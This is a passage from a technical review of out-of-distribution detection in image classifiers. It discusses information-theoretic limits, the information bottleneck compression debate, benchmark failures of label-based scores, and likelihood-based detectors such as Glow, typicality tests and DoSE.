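where H_b(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. When v is simply "ID or OOD", K is 2 and the second term vanishes. With equal numbers of each, H(v) is one bit, so H_b(p) ≥ 1 − I(v; z). If the features carry 0.1 bits about the answer, every detector that reads them must misjudge at least 32% of inputs. With 0.5 bits the minimum is 11%.

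By this inequality, a low error rate proves that the features carry information, but a high one doesn't prove that they lack it, because the detector may just be using them badly. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge this and state that their experiments do not directly measure the mutual information or prove that it is zero.

One of their own results shows how much the choice of score can matter. For a ResNet-50 trained on images of kidney tissue, MSP had an FPR95 of 76.6% on images from other domains, while the Mahalanobis score had 3.8%. The error rates are 40.8% and 4.4% if we include the 5% of ID inputs that each detector rejects and weight ID and OOD equally. By Fano's inequality, MSP's error rate implies at least 0.02 bits of domain information, and the Mahalanobis score's implies at least 0.74 bits. Both scores come from the same network, so at least 0.74 of the one possible bit was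 available, and MSP failed because it made poor use of that information.

This means that a bad result for MSP is weak evidence that information was lost. It does not refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns only training data, while Fano's inequality concerns a mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

### Do trained networks compress?

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that ordinary training follows the bottleneck. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks go through two phases. In the first, the layers gain information about both the input and the label. In the second, which is longer, they lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought this loss explained why deep networks generalise well.

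Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced this result with the original code and then changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The compression phase disappeared with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

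They traced the difference to how mutual information was measured. In a deterministic network with continuous values, the mutual information between input and features is generally infinite, so researchers sort the values into bins to get a finite estimate. As training increases the weights, most tanh outputs end up in the two outermost bins, and the estimate falls towards one bit per unit. Because the bins are not part of the network, this fall may be a poor measure of what the network itself has lost.

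The reply stated that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with a limited number of possible values. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) adapted its estimators to the network's activity and did find compression without saturating activation functions. The amount varied greatly between random initialisations, and a penalty on large weights increased it. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar result for ReLU networks on MNIST, which compressed with such a penalty (weight decay) but not without it.

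The dispute is still open in 2026. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that many of the earlier analyses are unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists.

For OOD detection, the total amount of information a network keeps matters less than what happens to the information irrelevant to its task. On this point, Saxe and colleagues partly agree with the theory they criticise. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 influenced the correct output and 70 were noise. The network's total information about the input did not compress, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones grew. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports that Gabrié and colleagues later found that ReLU networks can also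 compress if the task contains irrelevant information.

Those 70 irrelevant inputs, however, varied as much as the relevant ones, so a network that relied on them made errors, and training reduced their influence. A domain feature hardly varies in training, so it causes hardly any errors. If d is exactly 0 for every training input, the gradient for any first-layer weight that multiplies d is also zero. Unless weight decay shrinks it, that weight keeps its random starting value, and a test input with d = 10 then changes the features by an amount that depends on that value. Collapse on single-domain data would therefore be less certain than the theorem suggests, at least where the domain shows up as something missing from every training image.

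Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much information each layer loses in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from its output. In seven of the networks, the share of the variance they could recover fell from about 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, excluding layers that process one position at a time.

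Training was not consistently responsible for this apparent compression. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones raised the recoverable share in some networks and lowered it in others. The best predictor was how narrow the layer was compared with the variety in its input. The main decoder was linear, so it may have missed information that a more flexible one could recover. Still, the results suggest that much of the loss comes from the architecture, and a network trained without labels would share that part.

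### Neural collapse and spurious cues

Researchers have also observed a kind of compression in the features, called neural collapse. When training continues after the training error has levelled off, the features of each class's images move closer to their class mean, and the final layer comes to act like a rule that picks the class with the nearest mean. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects neural collapse to feature collapse, since a network in this state maps different images of a class to almost the same point.

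Neural collapse resembles the theorem's extreme case, in which the label alone determines the features. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cites work showing that binned estimates can measure how tightly the features cluster instead of a true loss of information, so neural collapse may also explain some of the disputed measurements.

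Tight clusters don't necessarily hurt detection. If ID features barely vary, even a small displacement makes an OOD input stand out, as long as the input doesn't fall into a cluster itself. Neural collapse describes the training images, so whether an OOD input falls into a cluster is a separate question. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that pull each test image's features towards the known classes before scoring them. The pull can raise the scores of OOD inputs as well, and one version that improved AUROC on validation data lowered it on the target benchmarks.

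Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to prevent feature collapse by adding a loss term that keeps the strength of the network's response to small input changes close to a target. Limiting strong responses alone was not enough, because a network that maps every input to the same point meets that limit. Penalising weak responses as well improved detection, but they call their explanation speculative. The penalty controls the overall strength of the response, so a network could satisfy it while not responding to changes in many directions.

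Spurious cues can make a network lose information about the object. Suppose every training photo of a boat shows open water and no other class does. Water is then enough to identify the class, so the network may never learn what a hull looks like, and a swan on a lake may get the features of a boat. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a classifier can discard a large part of its input when spurious correlations improve its performance on the training distribution, and gives this as a cause of feature collapse.

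The domain feature collapse theorem does not cover this case, because the water predicts the class and so is not independent of it. A detector that relies on water may accept the swan, and it may also wrongly flag a boat in a dry dock.

### Why detectors still catch many far OOD inputs

Detectors can work on far OOD inputs even if a classifier's features respond only to differences between known classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors succeed mainly because familiar features are absent from a new image, and much less because the network registers anything new in it. A detector built on a cat-and-dog classifier doesn't need a feature for wings to flag an airplane, as long as the airplane doesn't activate the features for ears and fur.

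In the two-property example, the test input was a hard case because its value of s = 2 is typical of class B. Suppose instead that OOD inputs have s around 0 with variance 1, because most of them show little evidence for either class. Softmax confidence then separates them from ID inputs with an AUROC of about 86%, even if the encoder has lost all information about d.

Dietterich and Guyer found the same pattern in trained networks. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes activated about six. To find which features were responsible, they blurred the main object in photos with known object outlines and recorded which features weakened. Across 857 photos of new classes, nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally respond to a known object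 and count in favour of its class.

The hypothesis that detection depends on familiar features also predicts that hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the objects in the ID photos did lower AUROC, from 67% to 54%.

Training on additional classes should help too, because it gives the network more features. In one experiment, researchers trained one network on ten classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the same ten plus 80 more, then tested how well each detected the remaining ten as out-of-distribution. AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6% with the extra classes, even though the detection score used only the logits of the original ten. The bottleneck argument also implies that more classes should help, since a property that is useless for separating ten classes may be useful for separating ninety. It would also explain why collapse is less of a problem for broad datasets. Yang,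 Kar and colleagues think ImageNet has almost no domain features, as they define them, because its classes span so many domains.

A third prediction has held up less well. Dietterich and Guyer expected the largest logit to work better than the Mahalanobis score, which also gives weight to features irrelevant to the predicted class. In their tests it did much better, with an AUROC of 88.3% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10. But all their networks were convolutional. With the transformer that Yahiaoui and colleagues tested, the Mahalanobis score beat MSP, a close relative of the largest logit, on both near and far OOD. Some networks evidently have useful information in directions that don't affect the logits.

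A detector that relies on familiar features being absent fails when an unusual input contains them. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a photo of a known object next to a new one will probably look normal, because the known object activates all the features that the score depends on. The same problem can occur without a known object in the photo, if the new class closely resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the classifier mistakes the new class for the known one with high confidence.

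## How often do label-based scores fail in experiments?

A label-based score's failure rate depends on the classifier, the ID data and the OOD inputs in the test. Researchers choose all three, so the error rates they report don't estimate how often a deployed system would fail. Those rates do show which combinations lead to many errors, and sometimes whether the errors come from the features or the score.

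Li and colleagues make the broadest criticism, calling OOD detection with supervised classifiers "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". They presented it in an ICML position paper, *Position* (2025). In the extended version, they test the claim on image classifiers and make parallel criticisms of text classifiers and generative models.

### What an oracle can find in the features

A distance score can do badly for two reasons. The features of ID and OOD images may hardly differ, or they may differ in directions that the distance doesn't emphasise. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues took two ResNets and two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K and three sets of OOD images: Textures, the nature photos of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes described below. They then split the error of the Mahalanobis score as follows:

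1. Train a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate ID from OOD features, and measure its AUROC on held-out images. The shortfall from 100% is the error due to indistinguishable features.
2. Find the principal components of the ID and OOD features together, which are the directions in which they vary most. Keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gives the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. The gain over using all the features is the error due to irrelevant features.
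3. Count whatever is left as other error.

In a hypothetical example, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 75% on all the features and 87% on the selected ones, and the oracle reaches 94%. Of the 25 points of error, 6 come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant features and 7 from other causes.

Both steps use OOD images that a real detector would not have. Li and colleagues treat the oracle as a stand-in for the best possible feature-based method and call its error irreducible. Strictly, the oracle limits only linear rules, not curved ones such as the Mahalanobis score. If a feature is close to −2 for one class, 2 for the other, and 0 for OOD images, every linear score on that feature has an AUROC of about 50%, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates the OOD images from both classes perfectly. With hundreds of features, a linear rule can separate the groups in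 many more ways, so the oracle may still be a good estimate of the best possible performance.

Selecting the relevant components raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. So the transformers retained much of the information that an image was OOD after training with labels, but the original score used it poorly.

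The best components differ from one OOD dataset to the next. For the smaller transformer, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but considerably worsened it for Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the right selection without knowing what the OOD inputs will be. Results for two scores designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone support this conclusion. On ImageNet-OOD, neither relative Mahalanobis nor ViM, which combines features with logits, improved more than negligibly on the plain distance for the transformers, and some results were worse.

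That argument rules out a perfect selection but leaves room for improvement. Müller and Hein's rescaling of feature vectors needs no OOD data and helped across 44 models. Li and colleagues themselves found that, with ResNet-50 features, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they moved the covariance matrix towards the identity, where the score no longer rescales each direction by its normal spread. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) measures a similar gap between an oracle and detectors without OOD data on different benchmarks, and cites the covariance result in support of its analysis. Some of the error that Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant features may therefore come from a badly chosen distance.

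### Confident about the wrong image, unsure about the right one

Two of the experiments are deliberately small. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes, but its Mahalanobis score separated dogs from them with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A second network, trained to tell cars from trucks, classified many dogs as trucks, with almost the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. Li and colleagues chose these classes to demonstrate the failure, so the experiments show that an accurate classifier can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but not that this is common.

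The larger experiments test two ways confidence can mislead. The first is that an ID image can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, and human annotators have recorded which labels are valid for each photo. Confidence was much lower for photos with more than one valid label than for other ID photos. When Li and colleagues compared only these multi-label photos with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit-based scores was around 60%. Low confidence was justified because these photos had more than one right answer, but the detector treated it as evidence that they were OOD.

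The opposite error is high confidence on an OOD image. Every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance on the "striped" category of Textures.

Li and colleagues also measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on all three OOD datasets. The average was 66.5% with MSP and also above 60% with the largest logit, softmax entropy and the energy score. With a ResNet-50, MSP accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD, 70.3% of iNaturalist and 66.2% of Textures. The largest network, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, still accepted 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD.

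Suppose a system with the average FPR95 receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it flags about 34 of the OOD images and misses the other 66. It also flags 495 ID images, so only about 6% of the images it flags are OOD.

Results varied somewhat between scores. On Textures, the largest logit had a mean FPR95 of 49% over the 14 models, compared with 60% for MSP. FPR95 is also a strict measure, because it depends on the lowest-scoring ID images. A detector can accept most OOD images at the FPR95 threshold and still have an AUROC near 80%, which means it ranks about four out of five ID-OOD pairs correctly.

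### What happened to the proposed remedies

If distances and confidence fail on different images, combining them should help. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the normalised Mahalanobis score to the normalised MSP. The sum beat both scores on Textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the two scores either. Distances and confidence evidently fail on many of the same images, as we would expect if both depend on the same features.

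Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. During training, it also receives images from an outlier dataset and learns to give them equal probabilities for all the classes. The loss is

L = (average cross-entropy on ID images) + α × (average cross-entropy between the outputs on outliers and a uniform distribution),

where α sets the weight of the second term. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and an outlier set of small natural images. Detection improved on most of six OOD datasets, though not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look nothing like the outliers.

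The remedy also lowered the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell by over 10% on images of known classes with changed appearance, including blurred and noisy ones, and it also fell on ordinary ID images. This is a serious drawback for a system that should keep working in bad weather or with a new camera. Still, the remedy worked as intended on most of the new classes, so the result is better evidence of a trade-off than of a failed method. The experiment also covers only one small network, one outlier set and one value of α.

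Bayesian methods start from a different idea. Instead of one set of weights θ, they keep a distribution over the weights that are plausible given the training data. The uncertainty about the label y of an input then has two parts:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + I(y; θ)

The last term, called epistemic uncertainty, is large when plausible networks make different predictions for the same input. Deep ensembles approximate it by training several networks and comparing their predictions. Many researchers see these differences as the right signal for OOD detection because training does not force networks to make the same predictions far from the training data.

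Li and colleagues object that disagreement also depends on the amount of training data. With unlimited ID data, only one set of weights remains plausible and the disagreement vanishes, although OOD inputs still exist. They fitted an approximately Bayesian final layer to ResNet-18 features of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached an ordinary classifier's performance.

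The argument has a gap, because more data narrows down only the weights that affect predictions on that data. Suppose a model's log-odds are a·s + b·d, with independent priors on a and b, and d is 0 for every training input. No amount of this data constrains b, so different plausible values of b still give very different predictions for a test input with d = 10, and the detector flags it. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore remain useful for a feature that never varied in training, although it vanishes as the data grows for features that did vary, which is probably the situation in the experiment.

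Another option is to add an explicit "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, into the "other" class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This fits the pattern with outlier exposure and MNIST, where training on outliers did not carry over to images unlike them. However, two classes are a very small sample of everything else, and a broader sample would surely cover more.

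The last remedy is scale. Across 54 models, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that level, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied more between models and depended more on the pretraining data. Some of the best models had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, so their high scores are little evidence of how well they detect classes absent from their training data.

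In a separate comparison of 12 models, even the largest DINOv2 network had more than 5% error due to indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six scores stayed below the oracle at every model size. Li and colleagues interpret this as a limit that scaling does not remove. But the oracle's AUROC of nearly 95% means that the largest network's features contain most of the information a detector needs. On ImageNet, the harder problem for large models is finding that information without examples of the OOD data.

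### Classifiers trained on a single domain

ImageNet spans so many domains that it is a poor test of domain feature collapse. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore built Domain Bench from 11 narrower datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon pathology, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each dataset, they held out a random third of the classes as adjacent OOD and trained on the rest, repeating this with five random selections. They took out-of-domain inputs from eight other datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes, textures and chest X-rays.

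The experiments used three networks trained on the labels. Two were pretrained, a ResNet-50 and a small DINOv2 transformer, and training updated all of their weights. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. This third network has no logits, so only distance scores apply to it.

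The figures below are average FPR95 in percent, first for adjacent inputs and then for out-of-domain inputs. Yang, Kar and colleagues used the OpenOOD code of Zhang and colleagues, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. Lower is still better, and random guessing still gives 95%.

| Score | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | DINOv2, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, contrastive |
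|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8 / 38.9 | 65.4 / 43.0 | – |
| Energy | 65.3 / 41.4 | 65.0 / 37.3 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 18.5 | 62.3 / 34.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4 / 25.8 | 61.9 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 32.9 |

These averages leave out the rock dataset, which Yang, Kar and colleagues call an outlier because some of its pictures come from other domains (one shows a marble countertop). Including it raises the out-of-domain averages for the fine-tuned ResNet to 41.9% for MSP and 18.7% for Mahalanobis. Under the theory, a dataset with several domains should be less prone to collapse, yet MSP had an out-of-domain FPR95 of 71.8% on rocks, the second worst of the 11 datasets. The rock dataset has only a little over 2,000 images, so poor training could also explain this result.

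Error rates on out-of-domain inputs were unexpectedly high for a task that should be trivial, since nobody would confuse a handwritten digit with a slice of colon. Still, every score did better on these inputs than on adjacent ones on average, and all were far from chance, so the results don't show that classifiers lose all domain information. The usual order was reversed for satellite images, where MSP had an FPR95 of 41.3% on held-out types of land and 49.8% on images that were not satellite photos.

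The clearest evidence that training on labels causes some of these failures comes from comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. With the nearest-neighbour score, fine-tuning made the network worse at detecting out-of-domain images, raising FPR95 from 0.9% to 25.4%. It improved detection of adjacent inputs, which are new classes within the same domain, lowering FPR95 from 79.7% to 61.9%. Yang, Kar and colleagues use this contrast to motivate a filter that screens inputs with the frozen encoder first.

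Results within a single dataset vary widely, as the fine-tuned ResNet shows for colon pathology:

| OOD images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out colon classes | 59.1 | 40.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.9 | 6.1 |
| MNIST (digits) | 38.2 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8 | 8.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 63.5 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 9.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.4 | 3.1 |
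| Textures | 96.1 | 13.2 |

To catch 95% of the textures, a detector using MSP would have to reject 96.1% of the colon images, which is slightly worse than guessing. For chest X-rays, it would have to reject only 3.3%. Microscope images of stained tissue consist largely of texture, so the features that separate the colon classes may also respond strongly to other textures. The paper's abstract gives an FPR95 of 53% for digits, but the detailed results list 38.2% for digits and 53.0% as MSP's average over the eight out-of-domain sets.

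Yang, Kar and colleagues also argue that collapse affects nearby domains, and cite an FPR95 of 41.0% on chest X-rays. That result is for ReAct, a score that limits unusually large feature values, and is the highest among the six scores they tested on this pair. Chest X-rays were the easiest OOD set to detect with MSP and the energy score.

The Mahalanobis score avoids much of the problem on colon images, as it did on kidney tissue, but it doesn't do so on every kind of image. On food photos, its result was 52.1%, not much better than MSP's 63.7%.

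### New classes or new appearances?

When a score does well on OOD images, it may be responding to something other than the new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to remove this confusion. They selected 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K also comes from, so that both sets would have similar photos. They excluded every ImageNet-1K class along with its broader and narrower categories. For example, they left out "frozen dessert" because ImageNet-1K includes "ice cream". They also excluded all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways, and spent 26 hours checking the rest by hand.

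They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for six of them. The first two columns are for detecting new classes, in OpenImage-O (an earlier test set from a different source) and in ImageNet-OOD. The last column is for detecting any image that the classifier gets wrong, which includes misclassified ImageNet-1K images as well as the new classes.

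| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Any error, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

Several newer scores beat MSP by three points or more on OpenImage-O, but none of the nine beats it by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute the newer scores' advantage on earlier test sets to differences in appearance between those sets and ImageNet-1K, and other experiments support this. In one, they zoomed in on a photo of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but the photo's ViM score, which had been higher than those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, was now higher than those of only 61.6%.

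They also tested whether the scores could distinguish unusual pictures of known classes, such as drawings and sculptures, from ordinary photos of new classes. With the new classes as the ones to detect, the AUROC was 48.0% for MSP and 38.9% for the energy score, both below the 50% expected by chance. A known animal in a drawing therefore tended to be scored as less normal than an object from a class the network had not been trained on.

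Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on training. Scores computed from networks with random weights, which have no training distribution, still rated blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as normal. On ImageNet-OOD, these scores performed at chance.

Classifiers here respond more to a change of style than to a new class, whereas on Domain Bench they responded too weakly to a change of domain. The difference in training data is a plausible explanation, since a network trained on a thousand varied classes needs many more features than one trained on six types of colon tissue. If the task defines OOD to include covariate shift, flagging the drawing is correct and should count somewhat in favor of the newer scores.

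Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also explain why the largest logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses by 2.8 points at finding errors. The two scores rank the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, and MSP is slightly better at giving high scores to correctly classified ID images. The largest logit's advantage on new classes comes only from giving higher scores to misclassified ID images.

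An invented example shows how this raises AUROC. Suppose the classifier gets 75% of the ID images right. The overall AUROC is then the weighted average of the AUROCs for the images it gets right and those it gets wrong. If MSP's AUROC is 86% for the first group and 62% for the second, its overall AUROC is 80%. A score with 85% and 68% has a higher overall AUROC, 80.75%, but is no better at recognising new classes. It is also more likely to accept images the classifier gets wrong, which makes it worse for someone who wants to know when not to trust the classifier.

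### Rankings that change with the random seed

Which score works best can also depend on the test data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, without tuning on OOD images. No score was best on all 16. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the network had all its training data, but on only three when it had a tenth of the data. They suspect that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from so few images.

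They also constructed two simple cases in two dimensions. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the training data and far from the boundary between the classes, so MSP assigns them higher confidence than any ID point. MSP's AUROC is 0%, while a distance score's is 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, and a few stray ID points lie near them. Here MSP's AUROC is 100% and the distance score's is 32.5%. The classifiers are perfectly accurate on ID data in both cases, so accuracy can't be used to choose between the scores.

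Even with fixed datasets, retraining can change the result. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 several times with different random seeds. Its accuracy varied little, with a mean of 92.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the share of house-number images that the nearest-neighbour score detected differed by 47 points between the best and worst seeds, compared with 7.5 points for MSP.

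Data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, had similar effects. With random cropping and padding, the energy score detected 62% of the house numbers. With blended pairs of training images, it detected 4%, and Mahalanobis became the best of the seven scores compared.

The rankings varied less between seeds on near OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the energy score and the largest logit were the top two for nearly every seed. Because the rankings varied more on far OOD data, a small difference between two scores there, measured on one trained network, is weak evidence that one is better.

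### The case for label-based scores

Some reported failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a near-OOD benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the training data, so the detector was penalized for correctly treating those images as familiar. Correcting the error raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. For ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues released a cleaner set, NINCO, after checking every image for known objects. Contamination is less likely to explain the mediocre scores on ImageNet-OOD, whose images were also checked manually.

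Label-based scores also do well on many far OOD inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that AUROC stays high for several detectors and many types of OOD data when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10. Even on Domain Bench, the Mahalanobis score with the fine-tuned ResNet had an average out-of-domain AUROC of 94.4%. There is also no obviously better way to train on labels than the standard cross-entropy loss. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four label-based losses on a ResNet-18, and cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC on both near and far OOD. An ordinary classifier with a distance score may work well for an engineer who mainly expects corrupted files or pictures of the wrong kind, if both are tested on the actual domain.

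Label-based scores are easiest to defend for users who only want to catch errors. These users don't need to know where an image came from, so the classifier's uncertainty about the label is close to the right thing to measure. It is reasonable, for example, to send an ambiguous photo with three valid labels to a person. In the comparison by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, MSP was the best of nine scores at detecting errors in all five tests, with AUROCs between 76.1% and 90.0%. But it still misses a dog that the classifier confidently calls a truck, which is an error as well as an OOD input.

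## How can a detector be built from unlabelled data alone?

Class labels determine which differences between images a classifier learns to respond to. Without labels, the network needs another training goal. One option is to model the distribution of the training images and use an image's estimated probability as the score. Another is to train the network on a task whose answers can be generated automatically, such as predicting the angle by which an image has been rotated, and to measure distances in the features it learns.

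### Likelihood as a score

A generative model learns a distribution from which it can draw new images. Many can also compute a density p(x), called the likelihood, for any image x. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of flagging inputs with a low likelihood to a 1994 paper by Bishop. The method worked in Bishop's test, where each input was a list of 16 numbers, far fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

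Glow, the model in the best-known experiments, is a normalizing flow. It computes likelihoods as follows:

1. An invertible network f turns the image x into a list of numbers z of the same length.
2. A fixed Gaussian distribution gives the density of z.
3. The network stretches some regions of image space and squeezes others, so the model corrects for the change in volume: log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

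Training adjusts f to raise the average log p(x) of the training images, and no step uses a label.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 dimensions of each image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.39. Over a whole image the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the model gives a typical SVHN image a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

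*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) reports a resulting AUROC of 6.5%, far below chance. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because likelihood works in the expected direction on other data. In Morningstar and colleagues' tests, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 detected photos of celebrities' faces (the CelebA dataset) with an AUROC of 91.4%.

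### Why a high density need not mean a normal image

One explanation is that an image can have high density under a model without being typical of what the model generates. Suppose a model treats each of the 3,072 numbers in an image as an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey, with every value at 0, but the model will practically never generate it. The squared length of a random image is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each averaging 1, so nearly all images lie within two or three units of √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the grey one. This thin shell is the model's typical set. It contains nearly all the samples, even though density is higher at the centre, because it has vastly more volume.

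Now suppose the OOD images have the same mean and half the contrast, so that each value has a standard deviation of 0.5. They lie about 27.7 from the centre, and their log-likelihood is higher than that of ID images by 3072 × (1 − 0.25) / 2 = 1,152 on average. Although the two groups don't overlap, likelihood ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

The house-number images in SVHN appear to be a case of this kind. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN has a smaller variance. They derived an approximation for a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. In this approximation, the smaller variance alone gives SVHN the higher likelihood, whatever the trained weights. The approximation also predicts that greying an image raises its likelihood, which experiments confirmed. Images of a single constant colour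 had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension (lower means more likely).

A typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply it to a batch of M images:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images. This estimates the entropy H of the model's distribution.
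2. Average −log p(x) over the batch, and take the absolute difference from H.
3. Draw many batches of size M from held-out ID images and compute the same difference for each. Set the threshold so that 99% of these batches pass.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches and all ten-image batches of house numbers, and falsely flagged about 1% of in-distribution batches. However, the test is weaker on single images, and a deployed detector usually has to evaluate images one at a time.

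It also fails when ID and OOD images have the same likelihoods, as happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. Morningstar and colleagues traced the overlap to the fact that log p(x) is the sum of log p(z) and a volume term, so differences in the two terms can cancel. For example, if the terms are −5 and 3 for a typical face and −9 and 7 for a typical CIFAR-10 image, both sums are −2, but either term alone separates the images.

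Their detector, DoSE (density of states estimation), therefore uses several statistics, which for Glow are log p(x), log p(z) and the volume term. DoSE computes them for the training images, estimates how often each value occurs, and scores a new image by the sum of the log-frequencies of its values. An image counts as normal if its values are common in the training data, whether they are high or low. For CIFAR-10 images tested on the model trained on CelebA, AUROC rose from 63.4% with the single-image typicality test to 86.1% with DoSE, and to 94.9% with a version that scores the statistics jointly.

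The next table gives Morningstar and colleagues' AUROCs in percent for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. *Forte* lists the 6.4% figure as 6.5%.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| Typicality, single images | 87.0 | 84.8 | 54.8 |
| DoSE | 97.3 | 97.6 | 56.9 |

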